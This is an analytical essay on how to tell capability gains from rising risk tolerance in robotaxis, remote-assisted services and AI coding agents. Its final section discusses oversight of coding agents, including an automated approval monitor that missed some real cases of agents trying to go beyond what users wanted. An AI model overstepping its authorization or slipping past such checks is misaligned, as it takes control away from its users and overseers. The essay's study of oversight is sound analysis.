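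Tesla initially withheld the descriptions of these crashes as confidential business information. In May it released all 17 narratives then on file, covering July 2025 through March 2026, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduced them. A monitor was aboard every time. The 15 crashes through January divide as follows:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
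| Another road user hit the Tesla | 6 |
| Tesla's system touched an object or a parked vehicle | 5 |
| A remote driver hit an object | 2 |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 |
| A punctured tire touched a curb as the car pulled over | 1 |

Tesla wrote the narratives, but they match the federal records where the two can be compared. For example, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records* reproduces records for September 2025 that list automated-driving crashes in Austin at 27 mph, 6 mph and 6 mph. Three of the September narratives give the same speeds.

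Tesla's own system caused five of the contacts, all at 18 mph or less, with a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a curb and a parked tow truck. That is one per 160,000 paid miles, about a third of the headline rate. These contacts suggest that the system has a weakness with small or awkwardly placed obstacles.

Claims that the cars crashed several times as often as people depend heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Grzelewski's article gives nearly four times the human rate, using Tesla's own figure for human drivers, while Fortune (2026) also reported eight times. In explaining its human benchmark, Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. A robotaxi operator may have to report a car that backs into a pole at 1 mph, which a human driver would probably not report.

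### Crashes without one

Driverless crashes began to appear in NHTSA's reports in May 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted three a month from May through July, nine in August and six in September. That makes 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles, or about one per 80,000 miles. There have also been 19 crashes with monitors since the service began.

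These counts can still change. Alvarez, using an earlier release, found two driverless crashes for June, while Motorhead later found three. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) opened an audit because Tesla had filed many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a data collection fault, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* also warns that reports may be incomplete or unverified. The reports can also overcount crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) says that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, in a study of crashes across the industry, discarded about a quarter of the reports as duplicates, incidents off public roads or events that were not crashes.

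Taken at face value, the cars crashed less often once the monitors had left. The rate fell from about 19 per million miles to about 12. Chance alone could produce that gap, since the 95% intervals run from roughly 10 to 31 for the monitored cars and 8 to 18 for the driverless ones. The two rates also measure different things:

- **Place.** The monitored crashes all happened in Austin, while the driverless miles come from six cities.
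- **Period.** Tesla had up to eight more months to improve the software, and traffic and construction changed as well.
- **Selection.** Monitored and driverless cars ran side by side in the spring, and Tesla decided which went where. If it kept monitors for harder routes or bad weather, the driverless rate would look better than it should.
- **Mileage.** The earlier figure counts paid miles, but the later one appears to count all driverless miles.
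- **Reporting.** A monitor can notice a scrape that the sensors miss. A monitor can also be hurt: the one hospitalization in the 17 narratives was of a monitor whose car an SUV had hit from behind. An empty car has no occupant to injure, so injuries per mile should fall when monitors leave even if the driving stays the same.
- **Supervision.** Monitors could stop the car, so the earlier rate leaves out every crash they prevented.

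The last difference favors Tesla. Suppose monitors prevented a share $p$ of the crashes that would otherwise have happened. If $r$ is the observed rate with monitors, the rate without them would have been

$$\frac{r}{1-p}.$$

With $r = 19$ and $p = 0.5$, the 2025 software would have crashed 38 times per million miles without monitors, and a later rate of 12 would be a threefold improvement. But nobody outside Tesla knows $p$. Electrek pointed this out in autumn 2025, when Tesla released its first mileage figure without saying how often monitors had intervened.

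Comparing driverless miles with later driverless miles avoids part of the problem. Motorhead's counts suggest that robotaxi crashes rose more slowly than mileage over the whole summer, although Motorhead says crashes rose faster. The robotaxis had nine crashes through July and had driven 380,000 miles by late that month, or about one crash per 42,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 more crashes over roughly 1.6 million miles, or about one per 107,000. The crash rate probably fell while the fleet grew, though the crash and mileage dates do not line up exactly and late reports may still raise the September count. This could reflect better software, or easier miles as Tesla entered new areas.

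### "Zero notable incidents"

On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice president of AI software, said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Elluswamy said any reported incidents involved others hitting a stationary Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

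By the rule of three, a clean record over 380,000 miles is compatible with one notable incident per 127,000 miles. How impressive the record is depends on what "notable" means, and it could mean at least three things.

The claim is false if it refers to any crash Tesla had to report, because the NHTSA data include driverless crashes from May and June.

If it means a crash that Tesla's system caused, the claim may be true. The two June crashes that Alvarez describes fit Elluswamy's account. One Tesla was waiting at a red light in Austin and the other was parked in a Dallas alley. But the monitored cars had caused such crashes once per 160,000 miles, so at that rate we would expect 2.4 in 380,000 miles. The probability of seeing none would be $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%. This is mild evidence of improvement, but it does not rule out, at 95% confidence, that the driverless cars were causing crashes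 as often as the monitored ones had.

If "notable" means an injury, the record is even weaker evidence. Live in the Future, a website that tested the claim, used a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about one injury crash over 380,000 miles and would have none about a third of the time. The site calculated that Tesla needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show it was better than the benchmark.

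The fleet passed a million miles in early September. By the end of that month, according to Motorhead, it had been involved in a driverless crash that sent someone to a hospital. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, in October, nevertheless claimed zero injuries over 3.1 million miles, if DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an automatically generated news item, summarized it correctly. Tesla may define injuries differently or attribute this one to something other than the robotaxi. Either way, a count of zero injuries is informative only if the company has said beforehand what it will count.

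### Crashes during remote driving

In five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counted, a remote employee was driving. In July 2025 a Tesla stopped at the side of an Austin street and would not proceed, so its monitor asked for support. The remote driver took over, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. The other three crashes happened after Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the remote driver took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

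Tesla reported its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five collisions, and in two of them it left the remote driver out of the field that records who was operating the car. Anyone sorting the data by those fields would blame the software for collisions that a person caused.

Leaving out the five crashes would make the software look more capable than it is, though. The car got stuck before at least four of them, and getting stuck is a failure of capability even though it hurt nobody. Crash data include such a failure only when the rescue ends in a crash, so they omit every stuck car that a remote driver frees safely.

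Motorhead found no description of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which rely on remote assistance. Tesla does use remote driving, so a person can be driving one of its cars even when the front seat is empty. As Motorhead acknowledges, remote driving does not by itself disqualify the cars from Level 4.

### Texas and California

Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area comes closest to a comparison where the software is similar but the rules differ. In Texas, Tesla certified its own Model Ys as Level 4 and received authorization to run them without a driver. In California, it lacks the permits for driverless rides, so it operates under a charter-transport permit with a person behind the wheel. Alvarez counted roughly 657 of these supervised cars in August, more than three times the number of Teslas Robotaxi Tracker listed for Texas and Florida.

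Most of the visible difference between Tesla's rides in Austin and San Francisco comes from permission, though a visitor who tried both might conclude that the technology was much further along in Austin. The software differs slightly, because the Texas robotaxis run a modified branch, and San Francisco's streets may be harder. But the law is enough to explain the person behind the wheel in San Francisco, because it requires one.

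The comparison does not show which state judged the software correctly. Texas accepted the company's own certification, so its authorization provides little independent evidence that the software is capable. The lack of a California permit doesn't prove that the cars would fail there.

The legal difference also affects the crash data. Companies file crashes under "automated driving" or "driver assistance", depending on the system. In the September 2025 records, Tesla's crashes in San Francisco and Palo Alto are filed under driver assistance, while most of those in Austin are filed under automated driving. The California cars may have been privately owned, but a supervised Bay Area robotaxi's crashes would presumably also be filed under driver assistance, so a count of Tesla's automated-driving crashes would miss them.

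### Did the software or the tolerance move first?

The sequence of events supports the view that Tesla had a real safety threshold, which its software gradually met. The company ran monitored cars, then empty ones, then a few without monitors, and kept the driverless fleet small for months. It cut that fleet in May, when expanding it would have pleased investors. Electrek, usually a severe critic of the program, called the cut a rational decision for safety. The rate of driverless crashes then seems to have fallen as mileage rose.

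Critics point to what Tesla knew when it removed the monitors. In July 2025 a robotaxi drove toward an oncoming train, and Elias Martinez, who runs a project tracking FSD's performance, told Fortune (2025) that incidents like this showed why the cars still needed monitors. The crash record did not obviously improve after July. January 2026, when Tesla removed the first monitors, was the worst month of the monitored period, with five crashes. Tesla was also under commercial pressure, because Musk had promised 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of 2025.

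The five January crashes are weaker evidence than they first appear. A bus caused one, a remote driver caused another, and the system caused the other three at 4 mph or less. The near miss came six months before the monitors left, which is a long time in software development. The critics' better argument is that about 800,000 monitored miles, with an undisclosed number of interventions, could not have shown that the cars were safe without monitors. Tesla may have had convincing internal tests, but it asked the public to accept the result without seeing them.

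Tesla's tolerance for risk, or at least its willingness to act on thin evidence, therefore probably increased before its capability did in January, on a scale small enough to limit the harm. The case that capability also improved is stronger from August, and the autumn crash reports should help to test it. If the driverless fleet matched its best October week all month and crashed at its average rate through September, it would have about 29 crashes a month. A count far below that would suggest better software or easier driving, while a count near it would mean that Tesla had expanded mainly by accepting more crashes.

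## People behind the service: remote helpers and hidden staff

Tesla's crash reports leave out successful remote help, and other public records rarely include it. Someone who sees an empty driver's seat therefore can't tell how often a person elsewhere solved a problem for the car. Remote workers may also help run automated drive-throughs and shops, and in at least one case they did most of the work.

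### How a car asks for help

Seven companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the company's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo gave the fullest account of a single request.

Suppose traffic cones narrow two lanes to one, but some cones are out of line and others have fallen over. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, uses this example. In a Waymo car, the exchange would go roughly like this:

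1. The software is unsure which lane is open. It slows or stops if necessary and sends a request along with its sensor data.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with the right certification for that kind of question.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers, for instance that the left lane is open.
4. The software checks the answer against what its own sensors detect, and then follows the advice, delays or rejects it.
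5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

Waymo told Markey in its letter that agents answer requests within seconds on average, and that the software resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent replies. The car keeps driving itself while it waits. Agents do not watch particular cars and are not expected to prevent collisions.

Requests range from trivial ones, such as checking whether a car is clean, to serious ones. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

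Delay matters much more in remote driving, where a person steers using a delayed view of the road, than in remote assistance, where the software still drives. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to its letter, staff may take over only at 2 mph or less and may drive at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

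Philip Koopman, who writes about the safety of automated vehicles, thinks the industry draws the line between remote help and remote driving in a way that suits it. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) describes a Waymo assistant in San Francisco who told a car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle. Koopman argues that for current systems, any remote help that involves moving the vehicle should probably count as driving. The assistant in this case plainly made a driving decision, though Koopman's definition may stretch the word.

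### The school bus in Austin

According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus that was loading students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

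Companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from his office, cited the incident as a reason to doubt this, and asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or was seeing an outdated picture. Neither explanation is likely. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, and the Waymo agents who may hold only a local license are overseas. The delay from Waymo's US centers is typically 150 milliseconds each way, and the bus was standing still.

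A more basic problem is that the software can veto advice only when it has good evidence of its own, and it often requests help because it lacks that evidence. If it had detected the bus's active signals with high confidence, it would have had little reason to request help.

The incident also makes it harder to judge the software fix from Waymo's school bus recall a month earlier. The car stopped, as the fix intended, then drove on because of a person's mistake. In a count of illegal passes, this would look like a failure of the fix. Remote help usually prevents failures but can also cause them, so the relevant failure rate is that of the car and its helpers together.

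### What Cruise disclosed in 2023

The most detailed public figures on remote help come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that grounded its fleet in 2023 after a serious collision. The New York Times reported on Cruise's staffing (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2023), and the company then gave its own numbers, which Gizmodo collected in *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*. The figures measure different things, though journalists often quoted them together.

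| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | Two people familiar with operations | How often workers intervened to assist a car |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Cruise | How often a help session began, including sessions the car opened before it was certain to need help |
| 2–4% of the time | Cruise | Share of a car's time on the road with a session open |
| One per 15–20 cars | Cruise | Remote assistants relative to driverless cars |
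| 1.5 workers per car | New York Times | The whole operations staff relative to cars |

Cruise's figures are consistent with one another. One assistant for every 15 to 20 cars could help each car for at most 5% to 7% of the time, so sessions covering 2% to 4% of each car's time would keep assistants busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. If the cars averaged 10 mph, which is a guess, a session every 4.5 miles would mean one every 27 minutes, each lasting about half a minute to a minute.

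Most of Cruise's 1.5 workers per car must have done work other than remote assistance, presumably cleaning, charging and retrieving cars. Cruise had one remote assistance post per 15 to 20 cars. Covering a post around the clock takes a little over four full-time workers, which comes to between 0.2 and 0.3 workers per car.

Those workers still had to be paid. DSHR's Blog roughly estimated that a robotaxi with no staff would come out $54 a day ahead of a car with an Uber driver, but $162 a day behind if it needed 1.5 workers at an Uber driver's pay. The estimate illustrates that a company can automate the driving and still lose money on labor.

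Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said that remote help was already so rare that reducing it further would save little money, and that human review was useful in some situations. If so, Cruise was not trying to minimize assistance, and its cars may have managed with less. The published rate of assistance reflects the company's spending choices as well as the software's ability.

### A question none of the seven answered

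Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles used remote assistance and what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office's report, published on March 31, 2026, found that none disclosed how often staff intervene.

Some of their reasons are better than others. May Mobility wrote that companies do not measure these sessions in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. This is a fair point, and Cruise's figures support it. Waymo called the information a trade secret and added that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of performance, since the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. But Markey had also asked how many sessions changed the driving plan, a count that would exclude the requests Waymo considers uninformative. Waymo's only remaining objection to that question is that the answer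 is a trade secret.

Older data do not fill the gap. Senator Edward J. Markey's original letter cited a former Waymo remote operator who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 "disengagements" in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. Markey called the discrepancy unexplained. The most likely explanation is that the two numbers count different events, and that most remote advice does not count as a disengagement.

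Motional came closest to giving a trend. It wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, thanks to better lane changes and other avoidance maneuvers. These figures are shares of all calls, so they don't show how often the cars needed help. Suppose the cars originally made 100 calls per 1,000 miles, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other ten stayed constant, a fall to 6% would mean that the total had dropped to about 11. If obstacle calls had stayed at 90, the same 6% would mean a total of 1,500. The second case is wildly implausible for Motional, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out. An increase in other calls could have offset much of the reduction in obstacle calls.

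Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced planned legislation that would include reporting requirements.

### What seventy agents can cover

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half of its agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely in the United States.

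The disclosure puts a ceiling on how much help the cars can receive. If $A$ agents are on duty, each helps one car at a time, and $N$ cars are running, then the average share of time a car spends receiving help is at most

$$\frac{A}{N} = \frac{70}{3000} \approx 2.3\%.$$

Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treated the number of agents as an important clue to how often the cars need help. A commentator quoted by Human Progress (2026) took that number as evidence that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without human input. If "situations" means driving time, the 2.3% ceiling on time with human help supports that conclusion. But Cruise's cars needed help for 2–4% of their driving time in 2023, so the ceiling does not prove that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

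It also assumes that every car is running. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. At an average of 15 mph, again a guess, about 1,600 cars would be on the road at once. The ceiling would then be 4.4%, higher than any figure Cruise reported, and each agent would cover about 23 moving cars instead of 43.

A calculation based on distance gives a similar result. If seventy agents spent every minute on one-minute calls, they could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for every 5.7 miles the fleet drives. That would be too few if the fleet needed help as often as Cruise's cars, which opened a session every four to five miles.

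Waymo's true rate is probably well below these ceilings, because agents need idle time to answer within seconds and some of the 70 handle collisions instead of routine questions. Waymo says that better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it will not publish the data, and the staffing figure can't confirm the claim.

Staffing ratios can also reflect rules. According to the same commentator, Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, and have since loosened the requirement. A Chinese company that moved from three cars per operator to ten might have improved its software, or it might already have been able to run ten and only needed permission.

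### The price of a call

If a car makes $k$ calls an hour, each takes $h$ hours of a worker's time, and the worker earns $w$ an hour, then help costs

$$C = k \times h \times w$$

per car per hour. The table applies the formula to invented pay rates and adds a monitor inside the car for comparison.

| Arrangement | Cost per car per hour |
|---|---|
| Monitor in the car, paid $30 an hour | $30.00 |
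| Six one-minute calls, $30 an hour | $3.00 |
| Six one-minute calls, $6 an hour | $0.60 |
| Thirty one-minute calls, $6 an hour | $3.00 |

An operator that moves the work from $30 staff to $6 staff can pay for five times as many calls with the same money. On the same support budget, it could put software on the road that needs help every two minutes instead of every ten. In the model of the launch date, cheaper labor lets the operator meet the backup condition earlier, and a service can expand with no technical gain.

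The formula leaves out waiting time. If agents are busy only half the time, the cost doubles. Starting from the number of people on duty makes it easier to include idle time. Seventy agents at $30 an hour, spread over 3,000 cars, would cost Waymo $0.70 per car per hour. Paying half of them $6 an hour would reduce that to $0.42. At these rates, Waymo's Philippine centers save it $0.28 per car per hour, which is unlikely to have decided whether any city got a service. Most of the saving came earlier, when Waymo removed the monitor from the car. Cheap labor matters far more to a company whose system constantly needs help.

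The time agents spend waiting for requests also protects a service when many cars need help at once. Koopman warns that a power cut or an earthquake could leave dozens or hundreds of robotaxis blocking roads while they wait for assistance. If 500 cars each needed a one-minute answer and 70 agents were available, the last car would wait about seven minutes, even if the agents had no other work. Average staffing costs make a lean operation look good because they don't show how it would handle such a surge.

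Some human backup comes from people the operator neither employs nor pays. When a Waymo car was in the way amid a shooting in Austin in 2026, a police officer got in and drove it clear, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo's count of 70 agents does not include that officer, and it would not include a passerby who closes a door left ajar. A full account of the help a car needs would include their work too.

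### Order takers and shop reviewers

Presto, a company that sold automated ordering for drive-through restaurants, told investors that its product, Presto Voice, eliminated human order taking. In January 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, had processed the vast majority of orders placed through Presto Voice.

Presto reported that about 95% of orders needed no intervention, but the SEC found that for Presto's own technology this rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) reports that the original version of that technology needed a human agent for every order, and that a more advanced pilot version needed one to enter about 70% of orders in the second half of 2023, leaving at most about 30% that went in without a person typing them.

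A measure that ignores remote workers can also miss real progress. Going from a person entering every order to a person entering 70% of them is a modest capability gain. A restaurant manager who saw only whether the restaurant's own staff had to step in would not have noticed it, because remote workers entered the orders the software didn't. Service could also have improved with no improvement in the software, if Presto had hired more or better order takers.

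Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) reports that the SEC ordered Presto to stop the violations but imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's financial condition and cooperation. The case was also about whose capability it was, because Presto had presented another company's technology as its own.

The evidence about Amazon's Just Walk Out is weaker. The system charges shoppers for what they take without making them stop at a checkout. In April 2024 a claim spread that it relied on more than 1,000 people watching shoppers. *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* notes that the details were contested, and that the workers may instead have reviewed video afterwards to check the bills. Amazon called the reports "erroneous" and denied that the technology relied on reviewers watching remotely. In a statement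 carried by Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports that its Just Walk Out technology*, it compared Just Walk Out to any AI system that puts a high value on accuracy, "where human reviewers are common".

Amazon denied that people watched from afar, but people could still have corrected many of the bills. A reviewer who checks a small sample to improve the software is doing quality control, while one who must fix a bill before the customer can be charged is doing part of the cashier's job. To tell which was more common, an outsider would need to know what share of purchases people reviewed before billing and how often they changed the total.

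Shops can hide the work of remote staff more easily than robotaxi companies can. A shopper may not mind if the receipt arrives an hour later, which leaves time for a person to look at the video, while a car at an intersection needs an answer in seconds. In general, customers who will wait longer for a result can infer less about whether a person produced it.

Amazon was removing Just Walk Out from its US grocery stores at the time, and many people connected the two stories. In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*, Del Rey (2024) reported that Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, disputed the connection. Amazon said the system suited quick trips for a few items, so the withdrawal may have had more to do with how people shop for groceries than with the system's accuracy.

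### Why a good system still asks

It is acceptable for a robotaxi to need help occasionally. Taxi drivers call their dispatchers too, and nobody concludes that they cannot drive. Miller argues that a car that doesn't ask for help in an ambiguous scene must either freeze and block traffic or proceed with unwarranted confidence. The robotaxi commentator Brad Templeton similarly wrote in Brad Ideas' *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?* that a few requests an hour were not a safety matter and did not hurt commercial viability. The cost formula supports his claim about viability, but the school bus and red light cases are reasons to doubt that safety is unaffected.

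Asking for help can also improve the software. Motional says that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, which should reduce the need for help later.

Koopman accepts that robotaxis will need people for a long time, but worries that if managers judge a car by how seldom it asks for help, engineers may set it to ask too little. Suppose the software would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 ambiguous scenes on its own, and assume for simplicity that human helpers are always right. With a cautious setting, the car asks for help in 200 scenes, including 45 of the 50 it would have gotten wrong, and makes 5 mistakes. With a bolder setting, it asks in 50 scenes, including only 25 of those 50, and makes 25 mistakes. The bolder setting cuts calls by three quarters and leads to five times as many mistakes, but the software's ability to read a scene is the same.

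A company could accurately report that drop in calls and present it as technical progress, even though the drop came from a change in its risk tolerance. A falling rate of help is good evidence of better software only if the failure rate doesn't rise, the roads are similar, and the helpers are no better than before. Waymo publishes enough about its crashes for outsiders to follow the failure rate, but not the rate of help. It has the rate of help for each city and time of day, because it uses those figures to decide how many agents to schedule.

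## Coding agents: longer runs and fewer approvals

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by taking actions in a loop. If a user asks it to fix a failing test, it reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the test, looks at the errors and tries again until the test passes or it needs help. Before it runs a command or changes a file, it may show the user an approval prompt, which describes the action, and wait for the user to accept or refuse.

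An agent can go longer without human contact because it fails less often or because its user has stopped checking. Robotaxi companies don't publish the equivalent figures, but Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, has published some of its own.

### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used data from Claude Code, where the company could follow a session from start to finish. It also used a sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, but Anthropic could not link those actions into sessions. For privacy reasons, a Claude model did most of the classifying.

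The study measures runs in turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

Supervision also varied with experience:

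| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may take every action without asking | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation for why both figures rise is that new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In terms of the five user roles described earlier, users move from approver towards observer as they gain experience.

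The difference between the columns probably overstates how much trust grows with use. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and some newcomers may not have found the setting that changes this. The sample includes only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start, and their later sessions ran on newer models.

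The data from other companies' agents show less supervision on harder tasks. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of steps. Across all tasks, people were involved in 73% of actions, which Anthropic considers an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

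### Would better models show up as jumps?

Claude's run lengths rose smoothly over a period that included the release of a major model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped at each model release if capability alone determined how long Claude works. The company infers that other causes contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product. It also infers a "deployment overhang", meaning that systems could handle more autonomy than they are given.

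The absence of jumps is weaker evidence than it seems, because users need time to find out what a new model can do. Suppose a release raises the longest run that users would accept, once they know the model well, from 25 minutes to 45. If they close a tenth of the remaining gap each week, the longest runs after $w$ weeks last

$$45 - 20 \times 0.9^{w}$$

minutes. That gives 32 minutes after four weeks and 39 after twelve, with no visible jump, although the release was the only cause. A smooth curve therefore fits the idea that users lag behind the models, which would be a kind of overhang. It does not show that capability contributed little to the rise.

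Anthropic also lists several factors that could have raised or lowered the number. Harder tasks lengthen turns, while faster models shorten them. The company's Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the model spent the whole turn generating output. Claude also ends many turns by asking a question, which Anthropic trains it to do when a request is ambiguous. A model trained to ask less often would run longer without being more capable.

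Changes in who uses the product can have a large effect on the 99.9th percentile of turn length. Suppose only heavy users have turns longer than 25 minutes, and that 20% of their turns exceed 25 minutes and 10% exceed 45. When heavy users account for 0.5% of all turns, one turn in a thousand exceeds 25 minutes. When they account for 1%, one in a thousand exceeds 45. The 99.9th percentile has risen from 25 to 45 minutes, although neither the model nor any user's behavior has changed.

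After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled by mid-February, and suggests that people came back from the holidays with narrower work tasks in place of hobby projects. Both explanations are reasonable, but the second weakens the original finding. The peak came in early January, and if going back to work shortened the longest turns, the holidays had probably lengthened them.

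Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives direct evidence that the work changed. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The estimated value of an average session, based on what freelancers charge for similar work, rose by 27%. People may have given the agent these different, more valuable jobs because it had become better at them.

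The same study counts how many actions Claude takes per instruction, which is a better measure than minutes because it does not depend on the model's speed. Claude took about five actions per instruction for people who seemed to be novices at the task and about twelve for experts, or 140% more. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on its five-point scale of expertise added 9%, or about 41% from bottom to top. So the user affects how much the same model does unaided, but most of the raw gap reflects other differences, such as the work that experts bring. The remaining gap may have little to do with tolerance for risk, since an expert can also give clearer instructions.

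### When software gives the approval

Users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some turn the prompts off. Auto mode is the company's compromise, which replaces most of the prompts with automated checks.

In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without asking, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Before the agent takes a riskier action, a separate AI model judges whether the user authorized it. If the model blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After repeated blocks, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

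In Anthropic's test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, the checks wrongly blocked 0.4%. The checks also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to go beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval for that miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The company considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for people who read each one carefully.

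Auto mode complicates the usage statistics. Suppose a session has 200 actions, 50 of which require a prompt under manual approval. The log would then show 50 human decisions. In auto mode it may show none, and the agent can keep working while the user is away, even though the same model is writing the code. Interruptions might even increase, because a user who no longer sees prompts can refuse an action only by interrupting.

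Users who switch to auto mode have become more cautious if they previously ran the agent with no checks, but have accepted more risk if they previously read every approval prompt. A count of auto mode sessions would not distinguish between these groups. Auto mode came too late to explain the rise in run lengths up to January 2026, but comparing later run lengths with those requires knowing which approval setting each session used.

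As with remote help for robotaxis, the failure rate that matters is the whole system's. If the checking model improves, an operator can safely leave the agent alone for longer even if the agent hasn't improved. This is a real capability gain for the combined system, but it would be a mistake to credit it to the coding model.

### More success with less help

Better evidence of a capability gain comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees becoming less watchful could explain the drop in interventions, but it would not explain why the success rate doubled.

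The two figures may not describe the same sessions, because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the interventions seem to be averaged over all tasks. A Claude model also judged whether the tasks succeeded. Employees had four months to learn how to instruct the agent, which could both raise the success rate and reduce interventions. Even so, a doubled success rate is a lot to attribute to better instructions from people who already worked at the company that built the tool.

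In a newer report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its research staff worked. Before June, the agents had worked less than the staff did. That is at least a threefold increase in about two and a half months, faster than any plausible improvement in the models. Many researchers run several agents at once, so the total can grow without any single run getting longer.

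The number of agent-workdays also depends on how much OpenAI will spend. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. A customer with the same model and an ordinary budget would give it much less to do. Agent-workdays are therefore a good measure of how much OpenAI relies on agents, but not of how capable the agents are.

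OpenAI's success rates are more useful for that purpose. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November estimates of how often agents completed research tasks without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

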